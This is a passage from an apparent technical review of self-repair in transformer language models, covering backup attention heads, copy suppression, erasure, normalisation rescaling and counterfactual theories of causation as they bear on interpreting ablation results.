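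Recent work makes some compensation of this kind likely. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) compares what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream, without reference to any output token. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to write a vector that partly reversed the previous layer's. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction roughly in proportion. Weakening a layer should therefore also weaken the correction that follows, whether or not the layer's output affects the next token. However, the paper does not measure how much of an intermediate computation survives an ablation. It also reports no such pattern in GPT-2, the family in which researchers have studied backup heads most closely.

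## How is the lost effect restored within one forward pass?

Four kinds of response can keep the output nearly unchanged after an ablation. A later head may take over the ablated head's function. A later component that was cancelling the head's output may have less to cancel. The final normalisation may enlarge the logits that remain. In many models, each layer also routinely removes part of what the previous layer wrote, and removes less when that layer writes less. Each response implies something different about what the ablated component was doing.

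### Takeover by a later head

In takeover, a later head does what the ablated head would have done. Rushing and Nanda suggest how this could happen. In the sentence about Mary and John, the steps would be:

1. Earlier heads add a signal to the residual stream at the last position, marking "John" as the repeated name.
2. The name movers respond to this signal by attending to "Mary" and copying that name.
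3. The name movers' output changes the input of later heads that can also copy names, and those heads attend less to "Mary" as a result.
4. If a researcher ablates the name movers, the signal from step 1 is still in the residual stream, but the later heads are no longer held back. They attend more to "Mary" and copy it.

To test this, Rushing and Nanda fed the backup heads the residual stream from just before the name movers, and the backups began to copy names. This is equivalent to ablating everything between the two groups, so it shows that the backups can copy names from this earlier signal, but not which of the skipped components normally keeps them from doing so. The backups also copied names in the intact model on more general text.

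Some evidence suggests that a head's output can signal that a task is already done. When Rushing and Nanda added the output of one GPT-2 Medium head, L21H1, back into its own input at three times its normal strength, the head's direct effect fell. Other heads, however, contributed more when they received their own output.

Step 3 has some support from the weights of GPT-2 small. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) calculated how a name mover's output for each of 141 names would affect the attention of later heads, and found that backup heads would attend less to a name that the name movers had just copied. Ahmad and colleagues found a similar pattern across ten later heads in the circuit. Heads responded more strongly to the name movers when their query weights, which determine what they attend to, were better aligned with the name movers' output (a correlation of 0.82).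 The weights that determine what a head copies showed no such relation.

It is less clear what the backup heads respond to. McDougall and colleagues removed the part of the name movers' output that raises the logit of "Mary" from the signal that reached the later heads. Most backup heads still contributed about as much as before. Something else in the name movers' output must matter, but the researchers could not identify it.

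In the Pythia models, Gupta and colleagues removed the output of the name-retrieving heads from the input of selected later heads only, so the rest of the network still received it. Heads that had contributed more after a full ablation now contributed about the same as in the intact model, or slightly less. The backups in these models therefore seem to respond mainly to changes the ablation causes elsewhere in the network. Steps 1, 2 and 4 could still be right, but step 3 is probably less direct than it looks.

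### Is it really takeover?

Ahmad and colleagues argue that an ablation recruits nothing, partly on the grounds that later heads respond in proportion to how much of the name movers' signal is left. But the four steps above predict the same pattern. If a backup head attends less to "Mary" the more strongly the name movers promote that name, its contribution will rise steadily as their signal fades.

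Takeover and loss of opposition can change a later component's contribution by the same amount, so telling them apart requires looking at its contribution after the ablation. A head that goes from adding 0.1 to adding 0.4 now contributes more to the answer, while a head that goes from −0.4 to −0.1 still works against it, though less strongly.

This distinction is hard to apply to whole layers. McGrath and colleagues describe the Hydra effect as one attention layer taking over another's function. But a layer's contribution is the sum of its heads' contributions, so it could rise because one head copies more or because another suppresses less. Measuring only the layer's total doesn't show which happened.

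Later components may also cancel a larger contribution before it reaches the output. Gong and colleagues tested twelve combinations of prompts and ablated heads, covering name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and duplicate-token heads. For each combination, they compared how much each head's importance grew after the ablation with how much that head's reaction protected the output. The two were positively related in eleven of the twelve.

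### Erasure and anti-erasure

An ablation can also have little effect because a later component was already cancelling most of the ablated component's output. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, an early component adds *x* to a logit, and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7*x*, which leaves a net contribution of 0.3*x*. If a researcher ablates the early component, the later one subtracts nothing, so the logit falls by only 0.3*x*.

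With *x* = 1, the early component has a direct effect of 1, and ablating it lowers the logit by 0.3. The formula for self-repair gives −0.3 − (−1) = 0.7, although no other component has replaced the early component's contribution. The later component's subtraction is called erasure, and the loss of that subtraction after the ablation is called anti-erasure.

The example depends on the later component responding to the early one. If a third component caused both the addition and the subtraction, ablating the early component would leave the −0.7 in place, and the logit would fall by the full 1. Finding two components with opposite effects is therefore not enough to show erasure.

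Anti-erasure is also limited, because a later component that only stops subtracting can restore no more than it was subtracting. In the example, that is 70% of the loss. If it had been subtracting 1.2, ablating the early component would raise the logit by 0.2, and the early component would look harmful.

### Copy suppression

The best-understood case of erasure is L10H7, the negative name mover in GPT-2 small. McDougall and colleagues showed that its behaviour in the name task is one instance of what it does on text in general, which they call copy suppression. For example, after the phrase "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" because it has already appeared. L10H7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which helps the correct continuation, "war", rank above it.

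The researchers checked both parts of the mechanism in the weights of L10H7. When the head's input was a prediction of a single token, it attended most strongly to that token for about 96% of the vocabulary. When it attended to a token, that token was among the ten whose logits it lowered most for about 85% of the vocabulary. The researchers then removed everything the head did except these two behaviours and ran the model on ordinary web text. The two behaviours accounted for 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions.

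In the name task, L10H7 and the other negative name mover, L11H10, suppress "Mary" because the name movers promote that name. McDougall and colleagues replaced the name movers' input to these two heads with activity from sentences with unrelated names. Both heads then attended almost equally to "Mary" and "John". When the researchers ablated the name movers themselves, these two heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair by later components.

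Most of the rest came from backup heads, whose attention shifts in the opposite direction to that of suppressing heads. When the name movers promote "Mary", a suppressing head attends more to "Mary" and lowers the name's logit, while a backup head attends less to "Mary" and so raises the logit less than it could. Ablating the name movers reverses both shifts, and each reversal increases the logit for "Mary".

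Gupta and colleagues' experiment of cutting the input to selected heads also separates the two types. Unlike the backups, the copy-suppression heads changed their behavior when they alone stopped receiving the retrieving heads' output: they suppressed the right name less. Suppression in these models therefore depends directly on the signal it suppresses.

Suppressing heads can also compensate for each other. Once L10H7 has lowered a token's logit, L11H10 has less to suppress. If a researcher ablates L10H7, the token stays highly predicted and L11H10 suppresses it more, so an ablation can underestimate how much a suppressing head lowers the token's logit. Ahmad and colleagues found slight evidence of this interaction. As they weakened the name movers' signal, L11H10's contribution first fell and then rose, and it was the only one of the ten later heads whose response was strongly curved. When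 they controlled L10H7 along with the name movers, L11H10's response became close to linear.

### Erasure by neurons

MLP neurons can also restore the lost effect by erasing less after the ablation. Rushing and Nanda ablated L10H11, a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M. They took the tokens on which that MLP layer compensated most and, for each one, found the neuron that compensated most. That neuron typically lowered the correct token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation. The MLP layer as a whole nearly always raised that logit, so the layer's total would not have revealed the erasure.

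A few MLP neurons often restore much of the lost effect. In Llama 7B, whose MLP layers have 11,008 neurons each, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of the ablated head's direct effect on more than 40% of the tokens examined. But the neurons differ from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten compensators on more than 16% of tokens. A researcher therefore can't identify these neurons once and disable the same set for every input.

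Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 60% of the layer's neurons barely change after an ablation. The changes in the other 40% add up to a noticeable amount, although many are small and cancel out. A handful of neurons can appear to explain more than 100% of a layer's compensation because other neurons change in the opposite direction.

Erasure can look like takeover if the ablation reverses a signal instead of removing it. In the true-or-false task that Ahmad and colleagues used, one neuron in layer 38 of Gemma 2 opposed the right verdict on true statements, with a contribution of −1.42. The researchers then replaced the activity of the two neurons that carry most of the verdict with their activity on the matching false statement, and the layer-38 neuron's contribution changed to +0.47. The neuron still opposed the signal it received, but that signal now favored the wrong verdict, so opposing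 it supported the right one.

### Rescaling by the final normalisation

Some self-repair happens even when no later head or neuron changes its output. If an ablation makes the residual stream smaller, the model divides the stream by a smaller number before calculating the logits, so everything left in it has a larger effect on them.

Rushing and Nanda derive the size of this effect for a head with no attention or MLP layer after it. Let *S* be the number that the intact model divides by, and *S*′ the corresponding number after the ablation. With *z* for the final residual stream and *u* for the stored vector of the right token, the intact logit is

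logit = *u* · *z* / *S*

The ablation changes the head's output by Δ*c*, so the stream becomes *z* + Δ*c* and the new logit is

logit′ = *u* · (*z* + Δ*c*) / *S*′ = (*S*/*S*′) × (logit + change in direct effect)

Here the change in direct effect is *u* · Δ*c* / *S*, measured with the original normalisation. Subtracting the intact logit gives

change in logit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × logit + (*S*/*S*′) × change in direct effect

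The first term is the gain from scaling up the existing logit. The second is the loss of the head's own contribution, which the rescaling makes slightly larger.

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, *S*/*S*′ is 1.02, and the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × −0.5 = −0.51. The logit falls by 0.21, so a 2% change in scale restores 0.29 of the 0.5 that the ablation removed.

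The repair depends on both the head and the size of the score. If a researcher measures a logit difference of 3.5 instead of a logit of 15, the first term is only 0.07, the score falls by 0.44, and the repair is 0.06. Rescaling multiplies every logit by the same number, so it can't by itself change which token has the highest logit.

Ablations tend to shrink the residual stream because components often write in similar directions. A head that strongly promotes the right token usually does so alongside other components, and removing one of several aligned vectors shortens their sum. Replacement output from an unrelated text is unlikely to align with them in the same way. Rushing and Nanda tested this on the last-layer head L11H2 in Pythia-160M, using the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. *S* was larger than *S*′ on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation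 and 100% with zero ablation. For another last-layer head in the same model, zero ablation sometimes raised the right token's logit even though the head's own output had also been raising it, and only the normalisation could have caused this.

### How much does normalisation explain?

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers and models. They present this as a sign that normalisation matters, not as a precise measurement. The average covers only the tokens on which each head had its largest direct effect, and they limited the share restored on each token to between 0% and 100%. An average of 30% could therefore partly reflect normalisation restoring more than the whole loss on 30% of tokens and little on the others.

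The paper also describes the figure both as about 30% of the direct effect and as up to about 30% of the self-repair. If a head's direct effect is 0.5 and self-repair restores 0.3, then 30% of the direct effect is 0.15, while 30% of the self-repair is 0.09. The paper's calculation uses the direct effect.

Later studies attributed smaller shares of the recovery to normalisation in other settings. For three neurons that react strongly in the true-or-false task, Ahmad and colleagues calculated that normalisation could account for at most 4.5% of the response. But they had swapped in activity from a matching statement, which doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream, and they note that their result doesn't apply to ablations that delete a component's output.

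Gupta and colleagues deleted outputs and split the repair exactly into its sources. The table shows the split for the experiment in which they removed about 0.8 logits of direct contribution from each Pythia model.

| Parameters | Total repair | Less copy suppression | Other attention heads | MLP layers | Normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.17 | −0.01 | 0.12 |
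| 1 billion | 1.02 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.09 | 0.05 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 12 billion | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

By these figures, normalisation accounts for between 3% and 18% of the repair. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's estimate, because the scores here are logit differences of about 4 or 5, and rescaling adds much less to a difference of that size than to a single large logit.

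The sources of repair differ greatly even between models trained on the same text. In the 410-million-parameter model, about two-thirds of the repair comes from copy-suppression heads that suppress less. In the 1-billion and 1.4-billion models, these heads contribute almost nothing, and nearly all of the repair comes from other attention heads. So a mechanism that explains repair in one model may not explain it in another.

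An ablation can remove only as much suppression as the intact model applies. The copy-suppression heads lowered the logit difference by about 1.1 in the smallest model and by about 0.2 in the largest, which partly explains why the larger model repairs less. The same limit applies in GPT-2 XL, where these heads lower the logit difference by 0.41. When Gupta and colleagues ablated ten name-retrieving heads, the network made up for 0.97 logits. Reduced suppression contributed 0.32 logits, other components 0.51, and normalisation 0.14. As they ablated more heads, almost no suppression was left to remove, and with twenty or more heads ablated, other components contributed at least twice as much as reduced suppression.

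The column for other attention heads does not isolate takeover. Gupta and colleagues labelled only two heads in each model as copy-suppression heads, and the column sums the changes in all the other unablated heads. Some of these may be opposing the answer less instead of taking over.

### Correction between neighbouring layers

Erasure may be much more common than single-task examples suggest. Patrawala and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream, averaging over about 100,000 tokens of text. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, the similarity between neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2. Layers further apart showed no such opposition. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the pattern.

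A value of −0.2 is small but far from chance. In Llama 3.1 8B, each vector has 4,096 numbers, and two random vectors of that many numbers would almost never have a similarity below −0.1. If two neighbouring layers write vectors of equal magnitude, −0.2 means that the later layer cancels a fifth of what the earlier one wrote. The correction is also learned. In OLMo 7B, it was missing after 5% of training and had begun to appear by 21%.

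Patrawala and colleagues varied how much of a layer's contribution the next layer received and found a proportional response. This is the same arrangement as in the example where one component adds *x* and a later one subtracts 0.7*x*.

When the previous layer's contribution was removed entirely, the next layer stopped correcting it and sometimes partly replaced it, with output that pointed in the same direction as the missing vector. This effect was strongest in early layers. The researchers note that it resembles self-repair, but they warn that removing a whole layer's contribution puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and that the replacement may be unrelated to the ordinary correction.

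There are other reasons to doubt that the correction explains self-repair. GPT-2 has backup heads and copy suppression but no general correction between neighbouring layers, so the correction can't be what restores the name in the Mary and John task. The correction is strongest in the first two-thirds of a model's layers, but researchers have mostly measured self-repair in later layers, where components affect the logits directly. A layer can also cancel a fifth of the previous layer's output without changing the part that matters for a given token.

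The correction is selective. The researchers split a layer's output into separate directions and calculated how the next layer would respond to a small change along each. They examined the fifty directions in which the layer wrote most strongly, which together account for at least 15% of the variance of its output. Along these, the next layer tended either to cancel the change almost completely or to strengthen it by about half. Ablating a component that writes in a cancelled direction might therefore have almost no effect, while ablating one that writes in a strengthened direction could change the output by more than the component adds.

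### What each mechanism implies about the ablated component

Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on a logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.1. The network has compensated for the other 0.4, and what this implies about the head depends on how it did so.

If a later head took over, the model has two routes for copying names. The ablated head contributed to the answer before the ablation, and the small drop shows only that the model can copy names without it, not that the model doesn't copy names.

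If a later component had been cancelling 0.4 of the head's 0.5, there is no second route. The head's net contribution on this input was 0.1, and the ablation measured it correctly. The head looked important because of its direct effect. It may still matter on other inputs, since the later component might cancel its output on one prompt but not on another. The same explanation covers ordinary correction between neighbouring layers, as long as the later layer only stops cancelling the head's missing output. If the later layer starts to write the missing vector itself, it may be a second route or a reaction to an unnatural input, and current evidence is not enough to tell which.

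If the normalisation supplied the 0.4, the repair is a side effect of the intervention. The ablation shortened the residual stream, so the model divided by a smaller number. No other component took over the head's function, and none had been cancelling its output. A different replacement value might have left the stream's length unchanged and shown the full loss of 0.5.

The logit changes by 0.1 in every case, so a researcher has to compare the later components before and after the ablation to tell the cases apart. With takeover, some of them contribute more than they did in the intact model. With anti-erasure, negative contributions shrink towards zero. With normalisation alone, the later components write exactly what they wrote before, and only the number the model divides by changes.

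## Why do networks contain backups they seem not to need?

Nobody ablates a language model's heads in ordinary use, so a head that matters only after an ablation would never improve a prediction. Training should have put its weights to better use, which is why McGrath and colleagues say that the Hydra effect looks like "a waste of parameters."

Some kinds of self-repair come from things the network does anyway. Normalisation rescales the residual stream on every pass, whether or not anything is missing. A component that cancels part of an earlier component's output also does so in normal use, which would explain why training keeps it. Rushing and Nanda first assumed that models were repairing themselves intentionally. They became more cautious when they saw how much normalisation contributed, and they suspect that other cases may also be side effects of putting a network into states that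 no real input produces. Takeover is harder to explain this way, because it requires a second component that can do the missing component's job.

### Dropout

Many networks are trained with dropout, which sets a random selection of the network's internal values to zero on each training pass. A network that relies on any single value does badly whenever that value is zeroed, so training favours spreading computation across many values. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, expect such a network to use many components on any input, even where a few would be enough.

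According to McGrath and colleagues, Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout caused the backups in GPT-2 small. McGrath's group says it disproved this, because its own 7-billion-parameter model was trained without any form of dropout and still repaired itself. This result shows that self-repair can arise without dropout, but dropout may still have increased the repair in GPT-2. None of these studies ran the cleanest test, which would be to compare the same model trained with and without dropout.

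*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that self-repair of the name mover L9H9 grew steadily as a model received further training on the name task. The paper suggests that dropout and a growing number of backup heads might explain the increase, but leaves this to future work. A simpler possible explanation is that L9H9 came to contribute more while the network kept restoring the same share of that contribution. Because the paper measures repair in logits, this alone would raise the figure.

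Dropout doesn't seem to encourage every kind of compensation. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that dropout may be why GPT-2 and Phi lack the general correction between neighbouring layers, since GPT-2 and Phi-3 both have it after their attention and MLP layers.

### Damage during training

McGrath and colleagues offer a different conjecture, that training itself may occasionally break a component, causing a "natural dropout". A network with a backup would lose less performance when this happens, so the backup would be useful during training even if it served no purpose afterwards.

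Attention heads can lose their functions during training. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training. In the 160-million-parameter model, head L4H6 began acting as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Head L5H9, which continued sequences such as the days of the week, lost that behaviour towards the end of training, just as L11H0 was showing more of it. The model's performance on the tasks stayed roughly stable. Tigges and colleagues think self-repair may have contributed to this stability, but didn't test it.

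In other cases performance did suffer. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports that Pythia models usually learn to match verbs to their subjects first, and the mechanism later narrows to fewer neurons. In a few unusual training runs, the models got worse at the task and the mechanism spread out again. One of these runs ended with a narrow mechanism, while another relearned the task but training ended before the mechanism could narrow. A setback in training can therefore leave a network with a more spread-out mechanism than it needs.

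These findings support the first half of the conjecture, that training sometimes breaks things, but they don't show that breakages produce backups. The weights keep changing between checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), so a head that takes over a lost function may have learned it only after the loss. Training also adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the current batch of text, and a future breakage doesn't affect that error. Dropout avoids this problem by removing something on every pass. Natural breakages would have to be frequent to have a similar effect, and nobody seems to have measured how often they occur.

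Two other studies show that the number of heads doing a job can grow, with or without breakages. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) compares the first induction heads to appear in three models of about a billion parameters with the induction heads at the end of training. Only about a third of the heads in the two sets combined were in both. Pythia and OLMoE lost some of their early heads, but OLMo kept all of its early heads and gained new ones. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) counts the heads in OLMo-2 that retrieve information from earlier in the text. The count was about 100 for the first 2 trillion tokens of training, then rose to between 300 and 449.

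Neither count shows whether the newer heads would contribute more if the older ones were missing. To find out when backups form, researchers would have to ablate the name movers at successive checkpoints and measure how the later heads respond. No published study appears to have followed self-repair through pretraining in this way.

### Layers that refine a shared guess

Rushing and Nanda discuss a third explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, the residual stream holds an estimate of the answer, and each layer updates it in a way that tends to reduce the remaining error. Several heads can reduce the same error, so when a researcher ablates the earliest, the next one acts as the backup.

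The heads that contribute less when they receive their own output fit this picture, as do the backups that copy names when they receive the name movers' input. Language models can also remain fairly accurate without their last layer. McGrath and colleagues cite earlier work that found image classifiers with the same additive design behave like ensembles of shallower networks, and that their layers often don't depend on one another.

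The correction between neighbouring layers may be another case of refinement. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer writes several candidate features and the next layer, using more context, removes the wrong ones. For example, at the "202" in "1,808,202", one layer might write features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove the first two. Correction is most frequent on tokens such as numbers, dates and punctuation marks, whose meaning depends heavily on the surrounding text. Patrawala and colleagues say they did not test this idea directly.

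The evidence from individual heads is mixed, however, because other heads respond to their own output in the opposite way. It is also unclear what normally keeps the backups from copying. Rushing and Nanda point out that some circuits, including the one for the name task, consist of specialised steps that have to happen in order. We would have no reason to expect this division of labour if every layer were just improving a shared guess. They suggest that some operations may require too many resources for many heads to share. The hypothesis may therefore describe the final copying of the name better than the steps that determine which name to copy.

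### Heads with other work to do

Backups are much less puzzling if they are ordinary heads that are useful on other text. The backup name movers copy names in the intact model on more general text, which would help explain why training keeps them, whatever they do in the name task.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked at what each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small does. They trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that split a layer's output into simpler features, and inspected the ten features most strongly associated with each head. They estimate that at least 90% of the heads have several unrelated roles. For example, L10H2, a backup name mover, also copies digits and completes web addresses.

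Heads that look redundant on one task can also differ on another. Kissane and colleagues investigated why models have so many induction heads and found that some mainly continue a repetition when a long stretch of text matches, while others respond to a short match. On a test where both kinds work equally well, one would look like a spare.

This explains why training keeps such heads, but not why they contribute more to the name task after an ablation. One possible reason is that training penalises overconfidence. According to Wang and colleagues, GPT-2 small gives the right name a probability of 49% on average, and other words could often follow "gave a bottle of milk to". If every head that can copy names did so at full strength, the model would give the name too high a probability and its loss would rise. Training could therefore favour heads that copy less when a name already has strong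 support, and those heads would copy more when an ablation removes that support. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, but it doesn't depend on dropout or breakages, because training penalises overconfidence on ordinary text.

Of the four explanations, this one has the most direct support, at least for GPT-2 small. It's also compatible with the others. Dropout could have increased the number of heads that can copy names, and iterative inference could describe how those heads each contribute to the output.

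### Are complex computations ever duplicated?

Li and Janson think a model is unlikely to have many "dormant" mechanisms for a sufficiently complex task, because "this redundancy wastes computational complexity". They make this argument while discussing a limitation of their ablation method, which replaces a component's output with the constant that harms performance least. They acknowledge that the method could activate mechanisms the intact model was not using, especially where the model can reach the same answer in several ways.

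If they are right, a null result would be stronger evidence against a complex mechanism than against a simple one. They don't test the claim, but some results from the name task fit it. In Gong and colleagues' experiments, ablating the name movers did far less damage than ablating the S-inhibition heads or the induction heads. Copying a name is a single operation that many heads can perform, but finding the repeated name takes several kinds of head working in sequence.

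Copying is also useful in almost any text, so that, rather than its simplicity, may be why models have many heads that can copy. The name task can't separate these two explanations.

The argument also assumes that backups are dormant, but the known backups are active in the intact model. Gong and colleagues ranked that model's heads by how closely the size of their output varied with that of the name movers. A listed backup ranked above another head 93% of the time. This is partly because the backups and the name movers are in the same few layers, and the figure falls to 78% when only heads in layers 9 to 11 are compared. If a head is already useful for other work, using it as a backup may require almost nothing extra.

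The argument is also weaker for models trained with dropout, where a spare copy is useful during training. Li and Janson themselves expect such models to contain more redundant computation, and GPT-2 small, the model in which they test their method on the name task, belongs to a family trained with dropout.

Even where the argument holds, it applies only to backups that copy a whole computation. A backup can duplicate a single step and share the rest. For example, the backup name movers can rely on the same signal about the repeated name as the name movers do. Ablating only the name movers will then have little effect, even if the network has just one mechanism for finding the repeated name.

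A network may also reach the same answer by a different route, which is no copy at all. In GPT-2 small, duplicate-token heads and induction heads both signal that "John" is a repeat, but they detect this in different ways. Tigges and colleagues found another such route in Pythia. There, copy-suppression heads helped with the name task by lowering the score of the wrong name. Both names already had high scores, and these heads pushed down the one that occurred more often. (The copy-suppression heads that Gupta and colleagues studied in Pythia mostly worked against the right name, so this route isn't always available.)

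Some alternative routes may be much simpler than the mechanism under study, because they only have to work on the prompts in the test. In the main template used by Gong and colleagues, the right name always comes first. A head that simply favoured the first name in the sentence would support the right answer there without detecting any repetition, but it would fail on sentences that begin "When John and Mary". Whether GPT-2 small has such a head is unknown, but it would use far less of the model's capacity than a second copy of the 26-head circuit. Even if duplicating a circuit takes a lot of capacity, that is no reason to expect simple substitutes of this kind to be rare.

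## Why is an unchanged output weak evidence that no mechanism exists?

Suppose a researcher ablates the head that seems to copy names, and the output stays the same. To conclude that the model does not copy names, the researcher needs four premises:

1. If the model copies names, this head does the copying.
2. If this head does the copying, ablating it changes the output.
3. The ablation removed what the head normally contributes, and the measure could have registered a change.
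4. The output did not change.

The conclusion that no copying mechanism exists follows if four things are true: the output did not change, the ablation and the measure worked, only this head could do the copying, and the output would have changed if the head had been doing it. The researcher has observed the first and can check the second. The third is often an open question. Even a researcher who has found the right head still has to assume the fourth, and self-repair makes it false. The three name movers in GPT-2 small copy the right name in the intact model, but ablating all three lowered the logit difference by only 5%.

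An unchanged output after ablation does not show what the component was doing in the intact model, which is what the researcher wanted to know. The assumption that it does is easy to miss because it sounds like a definition. McGrath and colleagues write that a loss of performance after ablation "seems like a reasonable definition of importance". By that definition, a component whose ablation changes nothing is unimportant, but it may still have contributed to the intact model's output.

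Even if all four premises hold, the argument shows only that the model doesn't use the mechanism on the inputs tested. A backup head may do very little in the intact model. A null result from ablating it would then be correct, even though the network contains a head that can copy names.

### Causes that make no difference

Philosophers have long tied causes to differences of this kind. David Hume wrote in 1748 that without the cause, the effect would never have existed. Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, developed this idea into a theory. If two events both happened, and the second would not have happened without the first, then the second causally depends on the first. An ablation tests for this dependence by showing what the network produces without the component's normal output. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability researchers have adopted this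 view of causation without paying enough attention to its known problems.

Lewis, the best-known defender of the counterfactual view of causation, held that one event can cause another that would have happened anyway. On his theory, dependence is enough for causation but isn't required, so he rejected the inference from "no difference" to "no cause".

In the standard example, from the philosopher Ned Hall, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw stones at a bottle. In one version, their stones hit at the same moment, each hard enough to break the bottle. If either child had not thrown, the bottle would still have broken, but it would be odd to conclude that neither stone broke it. Philosophers call this overdetermination, meaning that several causes act at once and each is sufficient for the effect.

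In the other version, Suzy's stone arrives first, and Billy's flies through the air where the bottle used to be. Suzy broke the bottle, but if she had not thrown, Billy's stone would have broken it a moment later. This is preemption, in which one cause produces the effect and so prevents a second, sufficient cause from producing it. In both versions, the bottle still breaks if we take away Suzy's throw, so we can't use this test alone to distinguish them from each other or from a case in which Suzy's stone missed.

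Mueller classes backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption. In a common example of preemption, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Billy's arrives after Suzy's has broken it. Backup heads in the name task may be closer to an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), in which two assassins take aim at a dictator and the second holds fire on seeing the first shoot. Similarly, the backup heads attend less to the right name while the name movers are active. The match isn't perfect, because the backups contribute a little even in the intact model.

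Mueller expects a single ablation to find the active component and miss only the backup, which is right if the backup compensates only partly. If it compensates fully, ablating the active component also leaves the output unchanged, just as the bottle still breaks without Suzy's throw.

Lewis dealt with preemption by following the chain of events between cause and effect. If the first assassin's bullet vanished in mid-air, the dictator would live, because the second assassin would already have held fire. The death therefore depends on the bullet, and the bullet depends on the first assassin. Since each link is a dependence, the first assassin is a cause, even though the death does not depend on the first assassin's taking aim.

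The direct effect of an attention head is what the model would lose if the head's output were removed from the final sum after every later component had responded to it. By then the backups have contributed only their usual small amount, so the loss appears in full. An ordinary ablation removes the output before the backups read the residual stream, so they can compensate and hide some or all of the loss.

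### Two components joined by OR

In a simple case of overdetermination, components A and B each detect that a name is a repeat, and the model answers correctly if at least one of them does. We score a working component or a correct answer as 1, and a failed component or a wrong answer as 0. The effect of an ablation is the intact model's output minus its output after the ablation.

| Ablated | A | B | Output (A or B) | Effect |
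|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Ablating either component alone has an effect of 0, and ablating both has an effect of 1. Adding the two single effects therefore gives an estimate of 0 for the pair, although together the components are responsible for the whole output.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, compare this arrangement, an OR gate, with two others. If the model needs both A and B (an AND gate), ablating either one has an effect of 1. If their contributions add up (an ADDER gate), each ablation removes one share. Single ablations reveal both components in either case. Chen and colleagues prove that interventions that put corrupted activity into a normal run, as ablations do, can recover every input of an AND or ADDER gate but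 not every input of an OR gate.

Automated methods for finding circuits can miss one or both inputs to an OR gate, where either input is enough to produce the output. These methods usually look for the smallest set of connections that reproduces the model's behaviour, so they leave out the second input because it adds nothing to the score. Methods that remove connections one at a time can keep one input, because it becomes necessary once the other is gone. Which one they keep can depend on the order of removal. Methods that estimate each connection's effect from derivatives in the intact model may find neither, because a small change to one input does nothing while both are on.

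Real components are rarely just on or off, but they can behave much like an OR gate when a later component saturates. Mueller describes two neurons that both raise a third neuron's activity, which levels off near its maximum. For instance, let the third neuron's activity be 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where *x* is its total input. That input is −2 without the two neurons, and each of them adds 5.

| Neurons active | Input *x* | Activity of the third neuron |
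|---|---|---|
| Both | 8 | 1.00 |
| One | 3 | 0.95 |
| Neither | −2 | 0.12 |

In one of Mueller's examples, ablating either of two neurons lowers a third neuron's activity by only 0.05, but ablating both lowers it by 0.88. Neurons can mask each other's ablation even if they respond to different inputs. In another example, one neuron responds to geographical terms and one to political terms, and both promote the names of countries. The two could look identical on a narrow set of questions, but a more varied set would distinguish them.

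Components can also be redundant when none of them is sufficient. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, treats factors that are neither necessary nor sufficient by themselves as one of the main difficulties in identifying causes. Suppose that three heads each add 2 to the score of the right name, and the model outputs that name if its score is above 3. A researcher who ablates one head at a time and checks only which name the model outputs gets three null results, because the other two heads still add 4. Testing each head alone also fails to produce the right name, because one head adds only 2.

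### What counts as an actual cause

Following the chain of events works in the assassins example but not in the one with Suzy and Billy. Billy's stone is in the air at the same time as Suzy's, so the bottle would break without hers. The breaking doesn't depend on any event between Suzy's throw and the breaking itself, so the chain of dependence never reaches it.

In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl (2005) proposed a more general test, which is whether the outcome depends on the event when certain other facts are held fixed. They describe a situation as a set of variables, each with an equation that determines its value from the others. McGrath and colleagues point out that neural networks already have this form. The input sets the starting values, each activation is a known function of earlier ones, and an intervention replaces one of these functions with a fixed value.

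On Halpern and Pearl's definition, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

- The event and the outcome both occurred.
- There is a way of setting other variables such that the outcome would not have occurred without the event. These settings must not remove the outcome while the event still takes place, even if some of the variables return to the values they really had.
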